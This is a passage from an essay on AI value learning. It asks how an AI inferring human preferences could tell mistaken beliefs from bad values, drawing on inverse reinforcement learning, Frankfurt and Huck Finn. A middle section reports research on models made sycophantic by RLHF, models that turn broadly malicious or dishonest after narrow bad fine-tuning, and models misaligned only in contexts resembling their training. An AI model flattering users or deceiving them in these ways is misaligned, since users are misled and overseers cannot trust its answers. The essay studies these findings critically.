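*Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that separate pairs producing the same policy. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two pairs, one in which the father is cruel and one in which he loses control. The father weeps after hitting his son and says he wishes he had not. Both pairs produce his whole policy, so both predict the weeping, and ordinary statistical updating leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The designer then assumes that expressions of regret are usually accurate. If this multiplies the odds of lost control by nine, its probability rises to 90%. As *Normative assumptions* explains, the designer could get the same result by giving the pairs different probabilities at the start.

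Regret is a sensible choice because people use it to tell others what they did not mean to do, but it has no moral content. If another father says he regrets having once let his son off, the same assumption treats his mercy as the mistake and severity as what he really wants. The provincial official regrets nothing about the water, so the assumption identifies no mistake there. The second post also uses strong emotions and the stories people tell about themselves as evidence, and acknowledges in *Normative assumptions* that different people and cultures would resolve the remaining conflicts very differently.

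A designer can also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls. Calling is rational if she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. It is also rational if she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confident play that he will. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning would see which estimate she made and how she used it, but they would still need to be confident that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

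Armstrong takes this route in his later agenda, where he locates preferences in people's mental models. The AI would try to find out what the father pictures as he raises his hand, and whether he thinks the world he pictures is better because the boy is crying or because the boy will behave tomorrow. That is much better evidence than the blow, but it helps only if the designer has decided that what the father pictures counts as what he wants, and that the loss of temper that sometimes bypasses it does not.

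Engineers who infer preferences from behaviour rely on normative assumptions, even if they don't call them that, and often get good results. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods in economics and machine learning that assume people maximise their expected reward, given their beliefs. In one case it describes, researchers used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers mostly know where they want to go and are fairly good at getting there, so assuming that they maximise expected reward does little harm.

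If an AI assumes that a father who hits his son pursues his goals competently and has accurate beliefs about his home, it will infer that he wants to cause pain, because his blows reliably do. That inference would harm the father's reputation, and his son. Assuming rationality therefore tends to make an AI mistake errors for vices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the AI draws false conclusions about the reward. A designer can use this to see how much error an assumption can tolerate, but someone still has to judge how rational the father is.

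Another approach is to learn the planner from examples in which the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this, and accepts that behaviour is not enough without such examples. A chess player's reward is easy to state, but for a violent father, somebody would first have to decide whether he was cruel or mistaken, and the AI would learn to decide other cases in the same way.

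So a designer can distinguish factual mistakes from bad values, but the distinction depends on assumptions that the designer chooses. In many cases, any sensible assumptions would give the same answer. For example, a man who poisons his guests because he mistook arsenic for sugar has made a factual mistake. The cases below are less clear.

### Beliefs that serve a prejudice

The official's brother-in-law owns several flats and will not let them to foreigners. He says foreigners do not pay their rent. When a clerk shows him records proving that they do, he says instead that they are noisy. After some foreigners have lived quietly next door for a year, he says they would be happier among their own people.

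When a preference rests on a false belief, the AI in Armstrong's agenda can make the preference conditional, so "trees can think, so protect them" becomes "if trees could think, protect them". For the landlord, the AI would keep "if foreigners did not pay, I would rather not let to them". Since foreigners do pay, this preference no longer counts against them. This works well for someone like Bela, who was honestly mistaken about the thefts.

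The landlord, by contrast, does not want foreigners in his flats, and this hostility probably leads him to believe that they do not pay. Correcting the belief would leave the hostility in place. An AI that accepted his stated reasons would make a worse mistake, because it would credit him with an ordinary wish to receive his rent and record no hostility.

Preferring the simpler explanation helps somewhat here, provided the designer has already ruled out the bizarre planners. To treat the landlord as an honest man with false beliefs, the AI has to assume a new, unrelated error each time someone corrects the last one, whereas a dislike of foreigners would explain all the errors. The AI could also check whether he demands the same proof from other tenants, or ask him whether he would rent to a foreigner who paid on time and made no noise.

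Removing the landlord's dislike itself would change a value, though this may be justified if he makes excuses to himself as well as to other people. Such excuses, which the official never makes, suggest that the landlord thinks a decent man should have a reason for turning tenants away. His dislike is a failing by that standard, so a designer could remove it on the landlord's own authority. If he makes excuses only to avoid trouble with the neighbours, they are evidence of caution, and he has no such standard for the AI to use.

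### Never having imagined the victim

An engineer in the capital is planning a reservoir that will dry up the wells of a village downstream. She knows from her map that the village exists, but she has never pictured anyone living there, and she gives its wells no weight in her plan.

In Armstrong's terms, the engineer may have no preference about the villagers at all, which is different from being indifferent to them. He told the Future of Life Institute that people lack even a partial preference over situations they have never considered, and that this is the hardest problem for his project. When a new situation arises, they fit it into a category they already have. For example, if a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like an autocrat, citizens may see a tyrant to resist or a bad government to put up with until the next vote. The engineer could likewise see the dry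 wells as a normal side effect of public works or as harm to a family.

Suppose the AI asks the engineer to imagine carrying water for her children from a mile away, and she is appalled. If she had no values on the subject before, the AI has prompted her to form one rather than changed an existing one. It hasn't corrected a false belief either, since she would have agreed all along that villagers need water. Whether this counts as removing an error depends on whether "full information" covers only facts or also what an experience is like. The case for including experience is strong, because the engineer would probably say she had overlooked something.

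But imagining things vividly does not always make people kinder. If the AI asked the engineer to imagine a villager sabotaging the dam, she might come to fear the whole village. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, according to survey research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann. A designer who lets the engineer picture the thirsty child but not the saboteur has made a moral choice, and probably the right one, about which facts deserve her attention.

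This kind of correction can't change what the official wants, because he already knows what life without running water is like. If someone has imagined the victim clearly and still wants the taps dry, the AI can make him care only by changing what he values.

### Values with a discreditable origin

Some philosophers argue that the evolutionary history of a value can discredit it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once swallowed a pill designed to make people believe this. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have good grounds for holding it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped a certain value and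 that selection does not track moral truth. If both are correct, the value lacks justification.

The broadest of these arguments apply to all moral values, and would leave a designer with no moral values to replace them with. Narrower ones apply to particular values, such as a taste for retribution or a preference for one's own species. Dale and Saad stress that all these arguments are extremely controversial.

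Suppose the official's contempt for foreigners comes from a tribal instinct that helped his ancestors compete with other groups. If he believes that foreigners deserve less water, this history may give him a reason to doubt that belief. But he may simply want their taps to stay dry, without believing anything about what they deserve. Learning where that desire came from would not show that it is mistaken, because he is not claiming that anything is true.

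The history would also discredit too much, because the official's generosity to his countrymen may come from the same tribal instinct as his contempt for everyone else. Dale and Saad describe a similar danger for AI systems. A system might correctly accept that tribal instincts discredit prejudice against other species, and then also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. To keep the official's kindness and drop his cruelty, a designer needs a reason to prefer kindness that doesn't depend on its origin.

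Acting on a debunking argument would count as fixing an error if the subject wants their values to take account of such arguments, or wants to defer to experts who do. Dale and Saad note that people may have these meta-preferences. It could also count as fixing an error on the view that moral facts are whatever a suitable process of reflection would arrive at. If a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but on reflection would drop this view once they knew where it came from, then its origin is evidence that the view is false. If neither case applies, removing the official's contempt because of its origin changes a value.

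Dale and Saad also suggest that when in-group beliefs have thoroughly shaped someone's preferences, a procedure that combines many people's preferences might exclude that person's. Excluding the official's preferences would protect the foreigners but would not correct him, and if he were the only subject, the AI would have nobody left to learn from.

They recommend that designers err towards AI systems that change their values too little in response to these arguments, because a bad response could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe system dangerous, while a good response would not make a dangerous system safe. This is good advice for a system whose values are tolerable to begin with. But a system built on the official's values is already dangerous to the foreigners, and caution about changing those values would leave them without water.

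## What trained AI systems do with flaws in human judgements

Nobody has built Armstrong's synthesis, so nobody can check what it would do with the official's preferences. But AI companies already train models on human judgements, some of which are bad. Training could copy the flaws, dilute them among better judgements, or make them worse. Researchers have found some evidence of each, though in systems much cruder than the one Armstrong describes.

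### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A common way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′:

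P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. If raters choose one answer three times out of four, the fitted scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose three raters in four choose the answer that praises a bad poem. They may believe that beginners need encouragement, they may know nothing about poetry, or they may be tired and find praise pleasant to read. The difference in scores is ln 3 in every case, because the calculation uses only their choices. The formula allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people also make systematic mistakes, which affect the scores just as considered values do. This is a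 case of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for behaviour in general. Hiring more raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions may also share the biases those conditions cause, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem.

A reward model lacks several parts of Armstrong's synthesis. It usually pools many people's choices about answers on a screen, not their preferences about how the world should be. Nobody removes the choices that rest on false beliefs or asks the raters about their meta-preferences. Experiments on reward models can therefore show what happens to flaws when a procedure weighs judgements without examining them, but not how well the synthesis's extra steps would work.

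### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. When the researchers challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

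Sharma and colleagues compared answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

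These raters were judging answers to someone else's question and could not look anything up, and the endorsements were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Their mistakes probably came more from ignorance than from a weakness for flattery. A reward model learns such mistakes from the raters' judgements, whereas a synthesis would try to correct the ignorance behind them.

Training can also enlarge a flaw. Shapira and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before this training and corrects it the rest of the time. Suppose also that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. The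 table gives the share of agreeing answers after training.

| β | Raters prefer agreement 3 to 1 | Raters prefer correction 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 8% |
| 2 | 69% | 3% |
| 3 | 87% | 1% |

In the middle column, raters showed a preference in three-quarters of their choices, and after training it governs almost nine-tenths of the chatbot's answers. In the last column, the same training nearly eliminates flattery. Training couldn't enlarge a chatbot's tendency to agree with mistakes if the chatbot never agreed with them to begin with.

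The strength of raters' preferences also matters. For example, raters might compare one flattering answer with ten corrections. They prefer the flattery to nine of the corrections by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth correction, which is superb, to the flattery by 99 to 1. If the flattering answer scores zero, the nine ordinary corrections score about −0.4 each and the superb one about 4.6, so the corrections average slightly above zero. Gentle training would then reduce flattery, even though raters chose it in most comparisons.

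To test whether reward models score agreement with a user's false belief higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had hinted at such a belief. Half the answers endorsed the belief and half corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others, so the same reward model can amplify or reduce a flaw depending on the question.

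Reward models also differ widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them and measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one that the user suggested. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attempt to remove the bias lowered most of the rates but raised one from 76% to 89%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models to find the stage at which sycophancy appears. Models that had only learnt to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did so. That later training can include imitating example conversations as well as learning from raters' preferences, so those preferences may be only part of the cause.

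Many raters would presumably disown these choices if somebody pointed them out. This is a guess, because research on sycophancy has not measured how people perceive the answers, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. If the guess is right, the raters have a meta-preference against rewarding flattery, and Armstrong's synthesis could use it to give those choices less weight. RLHF has no such step, so a synthesis might well do better with these raters, but it would do no better with the official, because he would stand by his choices about the water.

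### Whose views models reproduce

Flattery changes with the user, but models may also favour some people's opinions more consistently. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that 60 US demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some models matched the public much better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

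*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which chat models' opinions were closest to those of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 19 models, whose ideology varied with the part of the world they came from. These results do not contradict one another, because the studies used different models and methods. Together, they make it unlikely that training on human feedback gives every system the views of the same people.

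Elle compared the reward models with survey respondents, not with the raters who had supplied the preferences, so the lean may not come from the raters. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer built with the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

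Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. Over one run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early and then levelled off. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained with a third family of models, Qwen. These experiments used small models and one-word answers, and the values they compared, love and freedom, aren't flaws. But if inherited values can survive that much training, a reward model isn't a faithful copy of its raters. It may learn their vices in a weaker form, and it may also have vices from its pretraining text that the raters never had.

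Other evidence suggests that models underestimate malice. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. In some versions the doctor reports him. On a six-point scale, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's wish to harm the colleague between 0.47 and 0.97 points lower than human participants did. Nine other models also gave lower ratings than humans when the doctor reported the fraud.

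The difference was larger when people and the model explained a similar case in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of the human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. They also measured the model's internal activity and found little sign of malice beyond what its ratings showed, but its ratings of duty and concern for others were higher than that activity suggested.

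Reading motives charitably could be a serious weakness in an AI that has to work out what people want, because it might take the landlord's excuses at face value. It also wouldn't make the AI kinder to foreigners, since the AI could judge the landlord's motives to be good and still help him keep them out. However, the experiment was about whistleblowers, whose motives may deserve a charitable reading more often than landlords' excuses do.

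*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* also cites a finding that ChatGPT prioritises general human concerns over loyalty to particular groups. A model with that tendency would probably dilute the official's contempt if it learnt from many people besides him. But the tendency may not hold when he is the user. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity, so the official might receive a polite defence of his own views.

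### When a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The code alone therefore cannot explain the change, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever would write it.

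Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money and cars. One model was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not behave like this.

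Wang and colleagues also trained a model using only scores from an automated grader that gave high scores to wrong answers, with no bad examples to copy. Misalignment spread in this version too. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to learning from a rater with bad judgement, though few human raters would reward wrong answers so consistently.

Later experiments reproduced the basic effect in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four models from OpenAI and the Qwen series, and alignment fell in all four after training on the insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before training on bad advice, but more than 40% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. The misalignment rate was highest on questions about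 safety and harm, which were closest to the training data.

A widely discussed explanation is that a language model has already learnt to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a malicious speaker, even on subjects other than cars. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar set of patterns during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

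Researchers still dispute the explanation and some of the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that many tests could mix up faults the model already had, faults close to the training data and faults that had really spread. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Wang's team had reversed the misalignment with fewer than 200 good examples, but in Rao's experiments the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

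Most of this training data was uniformly bad and written to order by another model, whereas human judgements usually mix good and bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only once three-quarters of the code was insecure. Naturally occurring human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary raters, whose errors are scattered and seldom malicious.

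Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found that small amounts of bad data could make models less honest. When wrong medical advice made up just 1% of an ordinary training set, one model's honesty score fell by 25% and another's by 8%. They also reported that assistants trained on conversations with simulated users became more dishonest when 10% of those users were biased. However, on a separate test of deception, a model trained with 5% bad data deceived less often than one trained with none.

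Making a flawed model more consistent may not help. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that starts with risky financial advice and then trains for consistency between two versions of the same question. As the title indicates, such training can entrench the flaw. This fits the earlier argument that bad preferences can be as coherent as good ones, although consistency between answers is a much narrower property than the coherence of U_H.

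None of these experiments used one person's whole set of preferences, so they are only limited evidence of what would happen with the official. A synthesis that stored each preference separately, with its own weight, might keep his contempt for foreigners from affecting anything else. But a language model trained on his judgements might learn the general character of the kind of man who makes them. It could then extend his contempt to groups he has never thought about. It could also extend his generosity, and nobody has tested which would spread further.

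*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common remedies for misalignment can leave a model well behaved on ordinary questions but misaligned when the context resembles its bad training data. An AI trained on the official's judgements might likewise be considerate whenever his countrymen tested it and cruel only when the question concerned foreigners.

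## When people disown their worst desires, and when they endorse them

Armstrong's synthesis gives less weight to a preference that the subject disowns. A man who knows all the relevant facts could therefore lose a vice because he rejects it himself, without a designer overruling him. But this only works if he disowns the vice. Some people are ashamed of their kindness, and the synthesis would give less weight to that instead.

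### Desires about desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an influential article on second-order desires, which are much the same as the meta-preferences Armstrong later wrote about. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting it to govern what one does. An actor rehearsing the part of a murderer may want to feel real hatred on stage but be horrified at the thought of acting on it. An AI that took his wish as an endorsement of hatred would misunderstand him.

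Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, relied on second-order desires when he proposed that an AI should do what people would want if, among other things, they were "more the people we wished we were". The phrase is attractive because it leaves the correction to the people themselves, but it doesn't specify what sort of people they wish they were.

The example of Anton and Bela, two invented men who must decide what to do about their neighbours, shows how much depends on whether people disown or endorse their desires. Both men have now learnt that the neighbours are not thieves, so the only preferences left to weigh are malice and compassion. Suppose that disowning a preference halves its weight and endorsing it doubles it.

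| Subject | Malice | Compassion | Drive out | Leave alone | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton, with no view of his malice | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Anton, who disowns his malice | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Anton, who endorses his malice | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| Bela, with no view of his compassion | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bela, who is ashamed of his compassion | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

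The score for driving the neighbours out is the weight of malice minus the weight of compassion, and neither man needs an extreme opinion of himself for the result to change. Anton's shame has to remove more than 40% of his malice before he changes his mind. If it removes only a third, malice still has a weight of about 3.3 against 3 for compassion, and he still favours driving the neighbours out. Bela turns cruel once he loses more than a third of his compassion.

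It also matters why a person disowns a desire. Anton might dislike his hatred of the family next door only because it keeps him awake at night. Driving them out could solve that problem just as well as forgiving them would, since he would no longer have neighbours to hate. The AI would have to find out whether he objects to the feeling or to what it makes him want.

Endorsement can be misleading too, because people sometimes come to approve of what they are already doing. Richard Holton observes in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that most people want to see themselves as moral. Someone who does what he would once have condemned can change either his conduct or his judgement, and changing the judgement is very common. Holton cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who collected many examples of people who came to think their atrocities were right while they were committing them. If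 an AI interviewed Anton a year after he had driven his neighbours out, it might well find him prouder than he was before. That pride would be partly an effect of his cruelty, so it would be a poor reason to double the weight of his malice.

The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues include such justifications in their definition of the "dark factor", a tendency they think callousness, spite and similar traits share. A person high in this tendency has beliefs that excuse the harm he does, so he is presumably less likely to disown his malice than John, who is horrified by his own sadistic pleasure. Some of those beliefs will be false, and an AI could correct them. But a new excuse can easily replace an old one, as with the landlord who kept changing his story about foreigners.

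### Huck and Jim

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a famous fictional case of shame like Bela's, from chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a boy from rural Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks that he is helping to deprive Jim's owner, Miss Watson, of her property, though she never did him any harm. Then Jim says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal the children if he can't buy them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man he doesn't know.

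Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and his misery lifts at once. As he leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Two men hunting for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white.

Bennett uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling and distinguishes it sharply from moral judgement. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck's conscience is backed by principles and arguments, while Jim's words contain no argument and only make him feel ill. Bennett thinks that Huck acts on sympathy against his own morality, and that Huck regards this as weakness. It does not occur to Huck that slavery might be wrong. Back on the raft, he decides that he will never learn to do right and gives up trying.

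An AI asked to make Huck more like the person he wished he was would give him the nerve to hand Jim over. Armstrong's procedure might not, because it keeps a strong preference that conflicts with a weaker meta-preference. That rule looked like a defect when it preserved cruelty, but in Huck's case it may be all that keeps Jim free. A designer could help an ashamed Anton by giving meta-preferences more weight, but that would also make Huck more likely to hand Jim over.

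Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override feelings. "I don't give my sympathies a blank cheque in advance," he writes. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor should let the doctor examine the child, however much sympathy makes her want to stop. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that someone who did so should not have let particular horrors turn him into a pacifist. In his view, principles are useful because they help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy.

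Bennett says Huck failed to see that he could keep some principles and change others. The poet Wilfred Owen did this when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. After seeing a man choke in a gas attack, he could no longer believe it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Sympathy can reform a bad principle in this way, but Bennett gives no rule for when a principle should yield. He admits that he cannot prove his own morality better than the ones he calls bad, and relies on his readers to agree with him. Almost all of them will agree about slavery. A designer who told an AI to trust Huck's feelings over his conscience would be relying on the same agreement, and would need something else for cases where people disagree.

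### Whether Himmler felt any sympathy

Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had remained decent. His physician, Kersten, reported that Himmler said killing the Jews would be a great burden for him. Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a divided mind. Bennett infers that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but acted on his principles instead. If so, he was like Bela after his shame, though vastly worse.

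Holton thinks Bennett is wrong about Himmler. In the same 1943 speech, Himmler said that the SS must be decent to people of their own blood "and to no one else", and that worrying about the others would be a crime. He had already discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before the killings. Himmler blamed the pains on his constant efforts to discipline himself, according to his biographer Peter Longerich. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt ordinary sympathy for the people he persecuted.

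Holton's account seems better. Kersten's report does little to support Bennett's, because Himmler was complaining about his own burden. If Bennett were right, an AI could at least find some suppressed compassion in Himmler and restore its influence. On Holton's account, Himmler had no such compassion, and he resembles the provincial official, who is decent to his own people but has no feeling for foreigners that his principles could suppress or his shame could revive.

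Bennett also describes Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who seems to have avoided the conflict altogether. Edwards taught that God justly condemns sinners to eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. He thought the saints would feel no pity because they would know that God felt none and that pity was therefore wrong for them to feel. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's and suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. An AI that adjusted Edwards's feelings to fit his standards would have removed any pity he still had for the damned.

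### Whether endorsement is what counts

On one common view, a person's real self consists of the desires they endorse on reflection, so Huck's kindness to Jim would not really be his own. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) reject this view in *Praise, blame and the whole self*. They call Huck's case inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and in Huck's case the judgement is wrong and the act that violates it is right. Readers think well of Huck for lying to the slave hunters and don't see the lie as a lucky accident. Theories that identify people with their reflective reason or higher-order desires can't explain why.

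Arpaly and Schroeder propose instead that praise and blame depend on the whole self. They depend on how deep the beliefs and desires behind an act are, and how little these conflict with other deep parts of the person's character. Arpaly developed the idea in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Elizabeth Harman's *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) gives the book's central claim as the view that people deserve praise for responding to the features that in fact make an act right. Huck can do this while believing the act is wrong.

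A designer could borrow either idea. If the AI weighted preferences by their depth and ignored whether the subject endorsed them, Huck's affection for Jim would count in full, but so would the official's contempt for foreigners, which is deep and conflicts with nothing else in him. Arpaly and Schroeder can blame him for that contempt, but under U_H the taps would still stay dry. If the AI gave weight only to desires that respond to real moral reasons, the contempt would drop out. But then somebody would have to tell the AI what those reasons are, and the official would no longer be correcting himself.

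Other philosophers dispute that Huck deserves praise, or that Arpaly has described him correctly. James Montmarquet argues that Huck's act is not praiseworthy because he does not believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this claim. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) argues that Arpaly confuses responding to good reasons without reflecting on them with holding one's principles only provisionally. If Huck holds his principles only provisionally, he may be less committed to the morality of Missouri than he thinks.

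Zoë Johnson King objects that someone who doesn't know he is doing a certain kind of act does it only by accident, so Huck would deserve no credit for doing the right thing. Holton answers that cyclists turn by first steering briefly the opposite way. Most of them don't know they do this, yet they do it reliably and not by accident. He therefore thinks people could respond to moral reasons without knowing it, though he expects this to be rare and doesn't think it is what happens to Huck.

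Holton argues that Huck is torn. In the version of the novel Twain prepared for a reading tour he began in 1895, Huck says he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck has no settled judgement when he lies to the slave hunters, he cannot be acting against one.

Holton also doubts that sympathy and moral belief are as separate as Bennett supposes. He compares sympathy to eyesight. People usually believe what they see without deciding to. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, Huck's feeling for Jim pushes him towards believing that betraying Jim would be wrong, even though he has learnt the opposite. Twain had a similar experience at the age of ten, when he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man, who died within the hour. Twain believed that an owner had a right to kill his slave,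 but the killing still seemed wrong to him, though he could not have explained why.

This is encouraging for value learning, because it gives Huck moral standards on both sides of the conflict. An AI that asked him only about property would find the worse ones, but one that asked about friendship and trust might find standards he would recognise as his own. But an AI should be careful about how it interprets his guilt. In another passage that Twain wrote for the tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he made. Holton concludes that conscience checks a person's conduct against any moral code they have absorbed, including false ones. An AI that assumed expressions of regret were usually accurate would understand the weeping father correctly but misjudge Huck, who regrets having saved his friend.

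Matilde Liberti's *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) instead reads Huck's case as one of moral incapacity. Holton finds this less plausible because he can easily imagine Huck turning Jim in. If Holton is right, an AI that studied Huck an hour earlier or later might have found a different balance among his feelings.

Huck's affection for Jim came from outside him, from weeks of living with Jim on a raft, just as his racism came from growing up in Missouri. Their origins therefore don't show that his kindness is his true self. Another boy, brought up by abolitionists, might believe in equality but feel an unexplained disgust whenever he meets Jim. Many readers would presumably say that this boy's true self lies in his principles and that the disgust is foreign to him. They would be calling whichever part they thought better the true one. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* considers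 theories that locate the real self in a person's values and cares, whether or not the person endorses them, and argues that philosophers in this tradition should stop talking about real selves altogether. Somebody who expects an AI to find a good man underneath Anton's malice needs evidence about Anton, because calling a good self "true" doesn't show that he has one.

### Repeating the improvement

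So far Anton has improved himself only once, but the new Anton may want to improve himself further, and so may his successor. If each version is ashamed of its remaining malice and halves it, the weight falls from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. If each version is proud of its malice and doubles it, the weight rises from 5 to 10, then 20, then 40.

Even a good direction can lead somewhere terrible. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines in more detail the sequence that ends with a man who cares as much about rocks as about people:

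1. Armstrong wants to care more about other humans.
2. His second self cares about all humans equally and decides to care more about animals.
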